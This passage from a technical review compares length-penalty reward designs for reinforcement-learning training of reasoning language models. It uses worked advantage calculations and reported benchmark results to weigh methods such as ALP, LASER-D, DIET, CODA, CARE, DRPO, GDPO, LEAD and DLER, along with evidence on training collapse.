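In mixed groups, by contrast, the penalty has almost no effect even with the division. In the six-answer group from the earlier sections, the advantages of the 2,000-token and 6,000-token correct answers would differ by 0.0004. At this β, nearly all the pressure to shorten answers comes from groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, even though ALP's weight appears to rise smoothly with the solve rate.

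That may still work well when the model solves most of its training questions. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 question from Qwen3-1.7B. The model got 284 questions right every time and 25 wrong every time, so all-correct groups would be far more common than all-wrong ones. The floor would matter more on a harder training set.

The obvious fix is to let the penalty's weight fall to zero, as PACE does, or to discard all-wrong groups. RLOO would also keep the penalty in proportion, because it does not divide by the group's standard deviation as GRPO does. Xiang and colleagues recommend ALP for both RLOO and GRPO, but without that division the same β would have very little effect, so a designer would have to choose a new one.

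### Switching the penalty off

A weight that shrinks on hard questions still leaves some pressure to shorten their answers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) removes that pressure for all but the easiest questions. Its method, GRPO-λ, ranks the questions in each batch by solve rate and applies Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty to the top 20%. Answers to the other 80% get the plain reward of 1 or 0.

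They trained Qwen3-8B on questions from the DeepMath set that it had solved between two and six times in eight attempts. For comparison, they trained it with the penalty on every question:

| Training | Average accuracy, five tests | Length relative to the original | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1%, 15,326 |
| Plain GRPO | 82.3% | 98% | 72.7%, 15,154 |
| Penalty on every question, before collapse | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9%, 9,266 |
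| Penalty on every question, after collapse | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1%, 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4%, 8,714 |

Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps when the penalty applied to every question, while GRPO-λ was still stable at 100 steps. Before the collapse, the two methods had reached similar lengths and differed by 1.5 points in accuracy, so the main benefit of GRPO-λ was stability.

GRPO-λ also applies the penalty to only a fifth as many questions, so its stability could come from penalizing fewer questions rather than from selecting them by difficulty. Penalizing a random 20% of questions would test this. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy is hard to maintain if the penalized share is too large, which suggests that the share of questions penalized matters as well as which ones they are.

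Whether a question gets the length penalty depends on how its solve rate ranks within the batch, so about 26 questions in a batch of 128 always get it, even if the model solves none of them reliably. A fixed solve-rate threshold would exempt every hard question, but more and more questions would be penalized as the model improved.

### Targets that depend on difficulty

A designer can allow more tokens before the penalty starts instead of changing the penalty for each extra token. Liu and colleagues began with LASER, which gives correct answers a bonus for staying within a fixed length target. Their second version, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions. A question is easy if the model solves it in more than two-thirds of its attempts, hard if it solves it in less than a third, and medium otherwise.

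Every 20 steps or so, LASER-D resets these targets using about 500 monitoring questions. For each category, it takes the smallest length that satisfies

(share of answers within that length) × (minimum number correct in the category) ≥ 1

Out of eight answers per question, at least 6 are correct for easy questions, 3 for medium and 1 for hard. The target length must therefore cover a sixth of the answers to easy questions, a third for medium and all of them for hard. The designer sets a lower bound to keep the targets from becoming too short. Nearly every correct answer to a hard question gets the bonus, so LASER-D puts almost no length pressure on hard questions.

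LASER-D's improvement over a fixed target was modest but fairly consistent. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 40,000 competition-level problems. With LASER, which used a fixed target of 4,096 tokens, the model averaged 58.7% on four tests with 3,636 tokens per answer. With LASER-D, which used 4,096 as its lower bound, it averaged 60.3% with 3,520. At about 2,900 tokens per answer, LASER-D's advantage shrank to 0.4 points (57.5% versus 57.1%). With the 7-billion-parameter model, LASER-D scored 75.4% with 3,315 tokens and LASER scored 73.6% with 4,158. LASER-D both sets separate targets by difficulty and updates them during training, so these comparisons don't show which change helped.

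DIET, the method of Chen and colleagues, combines a variable target with a variable weight. For each question, it draws a target from the range

L_top·(1 − p − δ) to L_top·(1 − p)

where L_top is the largest possible target and δ is a buffer such as 0.1. (If the lower end is negative, it becomes zero.) If L_top were 10,000, a question solved 25% of the time would get a target between 6,500 and 7,500 tokens, and one solved 75% of the time would get 1,500 to 2,500. The sentence below the formula in the paper has the direction backwards, but the formula gives harder questions more room.

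DIET also avoids the distortion that GRPO causes. It normalizes correctness and length separately, then subtracts the length part multiplied by a weight proportional to the solve rate:

A = A_correctness − α·p·A_length

The weight α·p can no longer cancel. The weight is zero in an all-wrong group, so a short wrong answer gets no advantage. The length advantage in an all-correct group keeps the strength the designer chose.

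Chen and colleagues tested the two parts on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and problem set, with five mathematics tests:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 10,280 |
| Kimi k1.5's length term | 35.0% | 4,050 |
| Variable target only | 48.6% | 5,657 |
| Variable weight only | 49.9% | 5,723 |
| Both (DIET) | 50.2% | 6,097 |

The variable weight uses Kimi's length score but avoids the 15-point loss. The separate normalization explains part of the difference, so it can't all be attributed to following the solve rate. Without separate normalization, DIET performed so badly that Chen and colleagues left that version off their graph. Combining the target with the weight added little, since the 0.3-point gain came with 374 more tokens.

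### Rewarding longer answers to hard questions

CODA goes further and gives longer correct answers a bonus on hard questions. Its reward is

r = c·[1 + (0.2·w_hard − 0.2·w_easy)·σ(z)]

where z is the answer's length relative to its group, in standard deviations, and σ is the same squeezing function that Arora and Zanette use. The weight w_easy rises from 0 at a solve rate of 75% to 1 at 100%, and w_hard rises from 0 at 25% to 1 as the solve rate approaches zero. Between 25% and 75%, length makes no difference. Wrong answers always earn zero, and the trainer subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

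In the comparison at the start of this section, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6% on eight tests with CODA and 65.5% with plain GRPO, while CODA cut the average length from 3,546 tokens to 2,982. Nearly all the savings came from easier questions, and answers to hard questions stayed about the same length. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, answers shrank from 812 tokens to 203, while on AIME 2024 both accuracy and length were almost unchanged. The results were similar at 4 and 14 billion parameters.

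Wu and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to wrong answers. The model wrote much longer answers to AIME 2025 questions but got no more of them right.

### How well the solve rate measures difficulty

All these designs depend on an estimate from a small sample. If a model's true solve rate on a question is p and it writes G answers, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/G). At a true rate of 0.5, that comes to

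- √(0.25/8) ≈ 0.18 with 8 answers
- √(0.25/16) ≈ 0.13 with 16 answers

The effect of this noise depends on the design. With eight answers, a question the model solves half the time produces three correct answers in some groups and five in others, so PACE's weight will be 0.17 or 0.44. LASER-D puts the same question in the wrong category 29% of the time. The noise affects CODA much less because it uses 16 answers and has a wide neutral range. It applies a bonus or a penalty to such a question only about 2% of the time.

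Errors in a weight partly average out when the question comes up again in training, but ranking favors groups that scored well by chance. Suppose all 128 questions in a GRPO-λ batch had a true solve rate of 50%. The top 20% would still average about 67% correct, and the penalty would apply to them even though they were no easier than the rest. Dai and colleagues' training data came from the middle of the difficulty range, so chance probably affected many of their rankings.

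More samples would reduce the noise, but they can't show why the model failed. The solve rate falls whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer, runs out of tokens, puts a correct answer in a form the checker rejects, or is graded against a wrong reference answer. With a token cap, a question can look hard only because the model is too verbose. When Liu and colleagues trained with an 8,192-token cap, over 45% of answers initially exceeded it.

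Weighting the length penalty by solve rate can work against its purpose. If a model often falls into loops on an easy question, its solve rate drops, and the weight then reduces the pressure to stop looping. Apriel-Reasoner avoids this by applying the full penalty to wrong and truncated answers, although that brings back some of the risks of penalizing length regardless of correctness.

The measure also drifts during training. If the model's solve rate on a question rises from 25% to 100%, ALP's weight quadruples even though the question hasn't changed. Some drift is useful, because a model can write less once it is reliable. Drift can also correct excessive shortening, because the penalty weakens if shorter answers lower the solve rate. But the total pressure to shorten answers can grow during a run without any change in the settings. When Wu and colleagues trained CODA on easy questions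 only, the penalty for long answers quickly dominated.

### When difficulty doesn't predict the value of length

He et al. question the basic assumption that harder problems benefit more from longer answers. They sampled 64 answers per problem from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and compared accuracy at different lengths within each problem. Length made little difference on problems the model solved more than 75% or less than 25% of the time. On the rest, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for shorter or longer answers. Extra tokens may therefore be wasted on the hardest problems.

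The evidence is suggestive, but it compares answers that the model happened to write at different lengths. A long answer may be wrong because the model was already failing to solve the problem, in which case stopping earlier wouldn't have helped. Accuracy on hard questions is also so low that a doubling from 5% to 10% would look nearly flat on a graph.

Their alternative, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), doesn't use difficulty to set the direction of the length term. It sorts the answers in a group by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half:

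r = c + d·L/L_max

If the longer half is more accurate, d is +1 and length increases the reward; if the shorter half is, d is −1 and length reduces it. If they tie, d is 0. All-correct and all-wrong groups always tie, so CARE can't reward the shortest answer in an all-wrong group. It also never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, because L/L_max is at most 1.

CARE can still be generous to long wrong answers. In the six-answer group, one of the three shorter answers is correct and two of the three longer ones are, so d is +1. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the rewards and GRPO advantages are:

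| Answer | Tokens | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 1.25 | +0.43 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 1.50 | +0.86 |
| Correct | 6,000 | 1.75 | +1.29 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0.13 | −1.50 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Wrong | 8,000 | 1.00 | 0 |

Training would not discourage the longest wrong answer at all. The direction is also noisier than the solve rate. Even when length has no effect on accuracy, the two halves tie only about 20% of the time with 16 answers and a true solve rate of 50%. In the other 80% of groups, CARE still pushes length up or down at full strength. These pushes should cancel over many groups, but they make training noisier.

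He and colleagues checked the signal by recomputing it from random subsets of each group. When the full 16 answers showed a preferred direction, subsets of eight gave the same direction about 74% of the time and subsets of four about 51%. They also report overall agreement above 92% with eight answers, but that figure includes groups without a preferred direction. Many of those groups are all correct or all wrong, so their subsets always match the full group.

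They trained the three models on the MATH set and tested them on MATH-500 and three recent competitions, with these averages:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.2%, 9,049 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 58.6%, 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 58.8%, 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 | 57.4%, 6,907 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE had the best accuracy and the shortest answers at every size, despite the noise. ALP hardly differed from plain GRPO here, although Xiang and colleagues reported large savings.

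The results don't yet show that choosing a direction for each question caused the improvement. CARE shortened answers overall, and it applies its length term only in mixed groups. A fixed penalty restricted to mixed groups might do as well, but He and colleagues didn't include one in their baselines.

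## The case for fixing the update instead of the penalty

The designs so far all change the reward. Other researchers argue that the penalty's formula matters less than how the training procedure turns rewards into updates. They think a crude penalty can work well if this step is sound, and that even a sensible one can push the model in the wrong direction after GRPO has averaged and rescaled it.

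### A correct answer with a negative advantage

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with six answers to one question. Three are correct, and a correct-only penalty produces rewards of 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.255. The third answer is correct, but its reward of 0.2 is below the mean, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.17 and trains the model to produce it less often.

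The example depends on a very heavy length penalty, though. It uses Arora and Zanette's reward formula, and the three correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Those lengths give rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 only at α = 1, well above the weights of 0.05 to 0.4 that the DRPO team used when training with this formula. At α = 0.2, the 4,000-token answer would get a reward of 0.84 and an advantage of +0.79. Its advantage turns negative only when α exceeds about 0.9.

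A light penalty can have the same effect when most of the answers are correct. In another example from the DRPO paper, eight of ten answers are correct, and the longest correct one has 6,400 tokens. LASER-D adds a bonus of 0.5 to correct answers within 4,000 tokens, so seven correct answers get 1.5 and the longest gets 1. The group's mean is 1.15, which gives the longest correct answer an advantage of −0.25 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. The paper reports a negative advantage for this answer under all six published designs it checked. But its calculation for ALP sets β to 0.0001, a thousand times the value that Xiang and colleagues used. At their value, the penalty would lower the answer's reward by only about 0.0005, and its advantage would stay clearly positive.

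### Weighting correct answers against each other

DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) replaces GRPO's advantages with separate treatment of correct and wrong answers. It builds on DisCO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, especially the wrong answers the model finds most likely. DRPO adds a weight to each correct answer:

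weight = exp((1 − L/C)/λ) / (average of exp((1 − L/C)/λ) over the correct answers)

Here C is the maximum length, and a smaller λ favors short answers more strongly. Wrong answers get no length term at all. With C = 8,000, the three correct answers in the report's standing six-answer group get these weights:

| Correct answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1.52 | 2.76 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.92 | 0.23 |
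| 6,000 tokens | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The weights are never negative and always average 1, so strengthening the length term does not reduce the total reinforcement of correct answers relative to wrong ones.

The DRPO team trained three models for 1,000 steps and compared each method with the same method without its length term. On four mathematics tests, DRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and the model lost 2.6% of its accuracy. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut the average from 2,975 tokens to 1,841, and the model lost 7.1% of its accuracy. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO used 356 tokens instead of 1,563, and accuracy fell by 1.1%. DRPO also shortened answers to logic puzzles by a third without losing accuracy.

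Comparing each method with its own starting point is fairer than comparing final scores, because DisCO differs from GRPO in more than its treatment of length. But the tests capped every answer at 8,000 tokens, so they can't show how the methods compare on hard questions when a model has enough tokens to finish.

### Why some correct answers must lose out

Keeping every correct answer's advantage positive sounds like a reasonable goal. Li and colleagues, the designers of GR³, argue that it is too strict when a group contains many good answers. The limiting case, in which every answer is correct, follows from simple arithmetic. Subtracting the group's mean makes the advantages add up to zero:

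(r₁ − mean(r)) + (r₂ − mean(r)) + … + (r_G − mean(r)) = 0

If every answer in a group is correct, GRPO and RLOO give the answers advantages that are either all zero or a mixture of positive and negative. Any length term that distinguishes between the answers therefore gives at least one correct answer a negative advantage, however small the term's weight.

DRPO avoids negative values by not subtracting a mean, but this changes less than it seems to, because a positive weight doesn't guarantee that an answer becomes likelier. A model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to one, so training can't raise them all. With λ = 0.1, DRPO pushes up the 2,000-token answer about 150 times as hard as the 6,000-token one, so in an all-correct group the longer answer would most likely become rarer anyway. In ordinary policy-gradient training, subtracting a constant from every reward affects only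 the noise in the update and leaves its average unchanged. This is only approximately true for DRPO, which scores answers by their average log-probability per token.

In all-correct groups, then, a designer must either accept that longer correct answers become rarer or stop using length there. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, chose to stop using it. Their method first estimates the length at which the model is most likely to be right. It treats the lengths of all the answers, and of the correct ones, as two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the correct answers vary less in length, the best length is

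L_opt = (σ₁²·μ₂ − σ₂²·μ₁)/(σ₁² − σ₂²)

The method keeps this estimate within the range of lengths in the group. A correct answer then loses reward for each token beyond L_opt, and wrong answers have no length term. The weight is the largest one that leaves every correct answer with an advantage of at least zero:

weight = (share of wrong answers) / (mean length score − lowest length score)

In the six-answer group, both means are 4,000 tokens, so L_opt is 4,000 and only the 6,000-token correct answer is too long. Its length score is −2,000, the group's mean score is −333, and the weight is 0.5/1,667 = 0.0003. The three correct answers earn 1, 1 and 0.4. Since 0.4 is also the group's mean reward, the longest correct answer gets an advantage of zero.

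If every answer in a group is correct, the share of wrong answers is zero and so is the length term's weight, so SmartThinker can't shorten answers to questions that the model always solves. All-wrong groups have no length term either, so it can't reward a short wrong answer.

In groups that mix correct and incorrect answers, the bound allows a larger length penalty when fewer answers are correct. Suppose one correct answer in a group of 16 is too long. The largest safe penalty is 0.07 if 15 answers are correct, but 0.8 if only four are. SmartThinker can therefore penalize long answers most heavily on hard questions, the reverse of designs whose penalty follows the solve rate. The estimated best length offers some protection because it rises when longer answers succeed more often, but on a hard question it is based on only a few correct answers.

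Hu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC rose from 60.7% to 61.9% in 150 training steps, while its average length fell from 9,980 tokens to 5,169. After another short run, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 73.1% with 8,463 tokens to 74.5% with 5,382. Its AIME accuracy rose from 35.0% to 40.8%, or seven more correct answers out of 120. With a fixed weight instead of the bound, the smaller model scored 57.5% with 3,644 tokens, though part of the loss may come from the stronger compression.

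### Do wrong answers dilute the baseline?

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, raise a different objection to subtracting the group's mean. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − γL, where γ is the price per token, and a wrong one earns zero. If p is the solve rate and L̄ is the mean length of the correct answers, a correct answer's advantage before any division is

Aᵢ = (1 − p) − γ·(Lᵢ − p·L̄)

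They argue that the formula should compare a correct answer's length with the average correct length, L̄, but instead compares it with p·L̄, which is smaller. In their account, wrong answers lower the baseline, so correct answers receive too large a penalty.

The algebra doesn't support this. For two correct answers,

Aᵢ − Aⱼ = −γ·(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

The solve rate has dropped out, so wrong answers don't change the gap in advantage between short and long correct answers. They do raise each correct answer's advantage, because the first term, 1 − p, grows faster than the penalty as p falls. In the six-answer group, with the linear penalty at α = 0.1 applied only to correct answers, the correct answers have advantages of 0.50, 0.475 and 0.45. With three more wrong answers, these rise to 0.66, 0.63 and 0.61. The gap between the shortest and the longest is 0.05 in both cases. GRPO's division by the standard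 deviation separately makes the gap depend on the solve rate.

The average margin of correct answers over wrong ones does shrink, from 1 to 1 − γL̄, where γL̄ is the mean penalty. In the example it falls to 0.95, regardless of the number of wrong answers. This could matter with a heavy penalty, but the loss is small at ordinary weights.

Peng and colleagues' remedy, DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage), restores the margin. It computes one advantage from correctness and another from length, both with RLOO. The length part compares correct answers only with each other, using the same squeezed length score as Arora and Zanette. DDCA multiplies this part by the solve rate and a fixed weight, then subtracts it from the correctness part. The correct answers' length advantages sum to zero, so the average margin stays at 1. Wrong answers get no length advantage, so DDCA never favors a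 short wrong answer over a long one.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,470 competition questions and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2025:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 |
| RLOO, no length term | 68.1% | 6,061 |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 |

DDCA kept the accuracy gained from ordinary training while using about a fifth fewer tokens. The linear penalty hurt accuracy most on GSM8K, where it cut answers to 421 tokens and accuracy to 76.1%, compared with 1,211 tokens and 85.0% for DDCA.

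The test of DDCA's two parts fits the dilution argument poorly. When Peng and colleagues compared lengths across the whole group instead of only among correct answers, the model's answers were longer, at 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248 on MATH-500 and 11,111 instead of 9,616 on AIME. If wrong answers had made the penalty on correct ones too large, the answers should have become shorter. They conclude from this result that dilution weakens the length signal, which conflicts with their earlier account.

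RLOO is a likelier explanation, because it magnifies differences more in a small set. With two correct answers out of eight, comparing only those two makes the length signal 1.75 times as strong as comparing all eight. Scaling by the solve rate seems to have mattered more for accuracy. Without it, AIME accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, although answers were somewhat shorter.

### Normalizing each reward separately

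*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes two answers, and one earns nothing while the other earns either one or two rewards, each worth 1. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so meeting two goals counts no more than meeting one. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward within its group, multiplies it by its weight and then adds the results. The better answer now gets +0.71 for one reward and +1.41 for two. A final normalization across the whole batch keeps the overall scale steady.

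This is close to what DIET does, and it preserves the weight the designer chose even when the answers differ only in length. But it doesn't stop an ungated length term from rewarding wrong answers. GDPO's basic length reward is 1 for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. In a group of three wrong answers with 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 tokens, the two shorter ones still get positive length advantages.

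Separate normalization can also make a rare length violation count for more than correctness. For example, a group of 16 answers might include eight correct ones, with only one answer, a correct one, over the length limit. That answer and a short wrong one both get a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Under GDPO with equal weights, before the batch step, the long correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, for a total of −2.87. The short wrong answer gets a total of −0.74.

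A correct-only gate removes both problems. Liu and colleagues tested one with each method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens:

| Length reward and method | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.6%, 26.0% | 55.4%, 85.6% | 82.9%, 57.2% |
| All answers, GRPO | 94.1%, 0.5% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 83.8%, 0.6% |
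| All answers, GDPO | 93.9%, 0.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 84.0%, 0.3% |
| Correct only, GRPO | 93.2%, 2.7% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 82.9%, 8.6% |
| Correct only, GDPO | 93.9%, 1.4% | 57.7%, 12.3% | 85.9%, 3.8% |

On AIME, the gate, which changes the reward, raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, but it also let many more answers run past the limit. Switching the update from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy by 2.9 points without the gate and 4.4 with it, and also reduced the violations. This improvement in both accuracy and length is good evidence that the update matters. However, the gate also made training steadier, with only a slight early drop in accuracy. Without it, accuracy dropped sharply at first, and the model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps.

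The gate also gave the designer better control. Lowering the ungated reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. With the gate, lowering the weight steadily increased violations.

Removing GRPO's division worked badly in another GDPO experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools. They gave one reward for the right call and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with GRPO, 81% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without the division. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the division had probably helped by magnifying format differences when the calls were equally good. The same magnification makes a tiny length penalty too strong. Designers who remove the division therefore need to check whether the model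 still learns from any other small rewards.

### Changing the balance during training

*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts GDPO's separate normalization but argues that no fixed weight suits a whole training run. Length differences are informative while a model is learning to shorten its answers, but less so once the answers are similar in length. LEAD therefore raises the weight of whichever reward still varies and has room to improve. In the paper's runs, the length reward's share of the total weight fell from about 0.5 to about 0.07.

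LEAD sets each question's length target to the mean length of its correct answers and reduces the reward for longer or shorter answers. If no answer is correct, the target becomes the maximum training length. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, wrong answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 tokens would get length advantages of −1.02, −0.34 and +1.36 before weighting. LEAD therefore favors the longest wrong answer. Wei and colleagues accept this because they want the model to keep searching. The length advantage has a low weight later in training, which limits the effect.

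They trained several methods on the harder questions in the MATH set with a 4,000-token limit. The results are averages over five tests:

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9%, 9,213 | 68.2%, 6,631 |
| GRPO with a length reward | 48.1%, 1,847 | 59.3%, 2,482 |
| GDPO | 45.5%, 1,643 | 59.8%, 2,171 |
| ShorterBetter | 46.7%, 3,664 | 60.5%, 2,985 |
| DRPO | 50.7%, 2,647 | 64.0%, 3,466 |
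| LEAD | 53.4%, 3,714 | 65.2%, 4,417 |

At 7 billion parameters, GDPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO and wrote shorter answers, but at 1.5 billion it was 2.6 points less accurate, so separate normalization alone isn't reliably better. LEAD was the most accurate of the trained models but also wrote the longest answers. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy rises almost in step with answer length, so the methods may differ mainly in how much they shorten answers.

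The evidence for LEAD is stronger on the smaller model, where it beat ShorterBetter by 6.6 points at nearly the same length. Over three training runs, LEAD averaged 52.9% and DRPO averaged 50.8%. But with the length weight set to zero, LEAD's training setup still scored 50.6%, compared with 44.6% for the GRPO baseline. Wei and colleagues attribute that gap to other differences, including optimizer settings and the final batch normalization. Much of LEAD's advantage over GRPO may therefore have little to do with its length term.

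### A hard cap with better optimization

If the update matters most, a very simple penalty should be enough. ThinkPrune (Hou et al., 2025) gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer within a token limit and 0 to everything else. This reward has no length weight or comparison of lengths, and it scores all wrong answers the same regardless of length.

The results depend on how tight the cap is. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% using 9,980 tokens before training, and 61.0% using 4,802 tokens after training with a 4,000-token cap. After further stages at 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, it scored 56.9% using 3,274 tokens, and its AIME accuracy had fallen from 22.5% to 16.7%. In the GR³ comparison, even a 4,000-token cap fell well short of plain GRPO on AIME 2024.

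In the *DLER* experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the hard cap and blamed such losses on the optimization. They made three changes to GRPO:

- They divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy kept falling as answers shortened. With this change it began to recover after about 100 steps, and it ended around 3% higher at about the same length.
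- They raised the upper clipping threshold. GRPO stops a token from contributing to an update once its probability has risen too far. The affected tokens included words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning, and a higher threshold let the model keep learning from them.
- They used dynamic sampling to drop questions on which every answer earned the same reward.

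Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens before and after training:

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 84.3%, 5,500 | 87.0%, 1,652 | 29.8%, 16,916 | 34.4%, 3,551 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 93.6%, 3,999 | 94.2%, 1,634 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 55.6%, 3,230 |
| Nemotron 8B | 95.4%, 3,069 | 95.0%, 1,843 | 66.4%, 9,899 | 63.5%, 3,867 |

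For the two DeepSeek models, the cap shortened AIME answers by more than three-quarters without lowering accuracy. It also shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong AIME answers from 736 reasoning steps to 131, whereas a correct-only gate by itself does nothing about long wrong answers. The stronger Nemotron model lost almost three points on AIME, which Liu and colleagues attribute to public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the loss by scaling down the largest changes from training and adding only those to the original model, but this made answers longer.

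These comparisons use the model before training as the baseline. They show that a capped model can match its starting point, but they don't show how well the same recipe would have done without a cap.

Liu and colleagues also combined their recipe with three other length terms. None consistently gave both higher accuracy and shorter answers than the rest, and the team concludes that the penalty only selects a point on the trade-off between accuracy and length. But two of the three, L1's second reward and LASER, give wrong answers no reward, as the hard cap does, and the experiment didn't include a fixed per-token penalty on every answer. It supports the claim that the formula matters little among fairly safe designs, but is weaker evidence about designs that can favor short wrong answers.

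### Training only on short correct answers

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) simplifies the update even further. At each step, the model writes several new answers to each question and learns to imitate the correct ones of up to 3,500 tokens. This removes the advantages and the term that many GRPO recipes use to keep the model close to its original version.

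Wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, so the method can't reward them for being short. Zhao and colleagues also credit it with not penalizing correct answers that run slightly over the limit. But as with DRPO, avoiding negative values does little to protect those answers, because training that makes the kept answers more likely makes the discarded ones less likely on average. Subtracting the mean would give nearly the same average update with less noise.

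They tested the method on five mathematics sets:

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0%, 10,178 | 73.3%, 8,199 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8%, 2,806 | 69.7%, 4,188 |
| On-policy fine-tuning | 59.9%, 2,186 | 72.8%, 2,454 |

The simpler method beat ThinkPrune on accuracy and length. It also used about half the memory and time per step and converged in about 30% of the total training time. But it needed fresh answers: when the model trained for longer on each fixed batch of its own filtered answers, accuracy dropped substantially and length fell only modestly.

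Zhao and colleagues divide each answer's contribution to the loss by the length of the longest answer in the batch. When they divided by the answer's own length instead, as the original GRPO loss does, length and accuracy both fell nearly to zero after about 250 steps. This change brings back GRPO's bias toward shorter correct answers, which made the run collapse even though it trained only on correct answers.

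## Does charging wrong answers for length cause collapse?

Researchers disagree about why runs with a length term collapse. Lee and colleagues, in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers ruins a long enough run. Li and colleagues blamed the lack of a gate when their run with Kimi k1.5's length term collapsed. But Zhang and colleagues penalized wrong answers without losing accuracy, and *ERR+* lost only a little. Dai and colleagues' correct-only baseline collapsed even though it didn't penalize wrong answers for length.

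### The ACOER runs

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, as groundwork for their method, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per question, and varied only the reward between runs. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reasoning length on MATH-500 fell below about 500 tokens and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

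In the main series, the reward was

- 1 + 0.3·(1 − L/L_max) for a correct answer
- −β·(1 − L/L_max) for a wrong answer

where L counts only the reasoning tokens and L_max is 8,192. Every answer also got 1 point for correct formatting. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens, this time including the final answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
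|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
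| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two without it. Across 11 reward configurations, Lee and colleagues report collapse in all 8 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in 1 of 6 cases without one. They conclude that a correct-only gate is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse.

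The counts are hard to reconstruct because they add up to 14 (8 and 6), but the paper gives formulas for only nine rewards. If we use those formulas and count both β = 0 runs, the split is 6 of 6 versus 1 of 4.

### Which wrong answers lost reward

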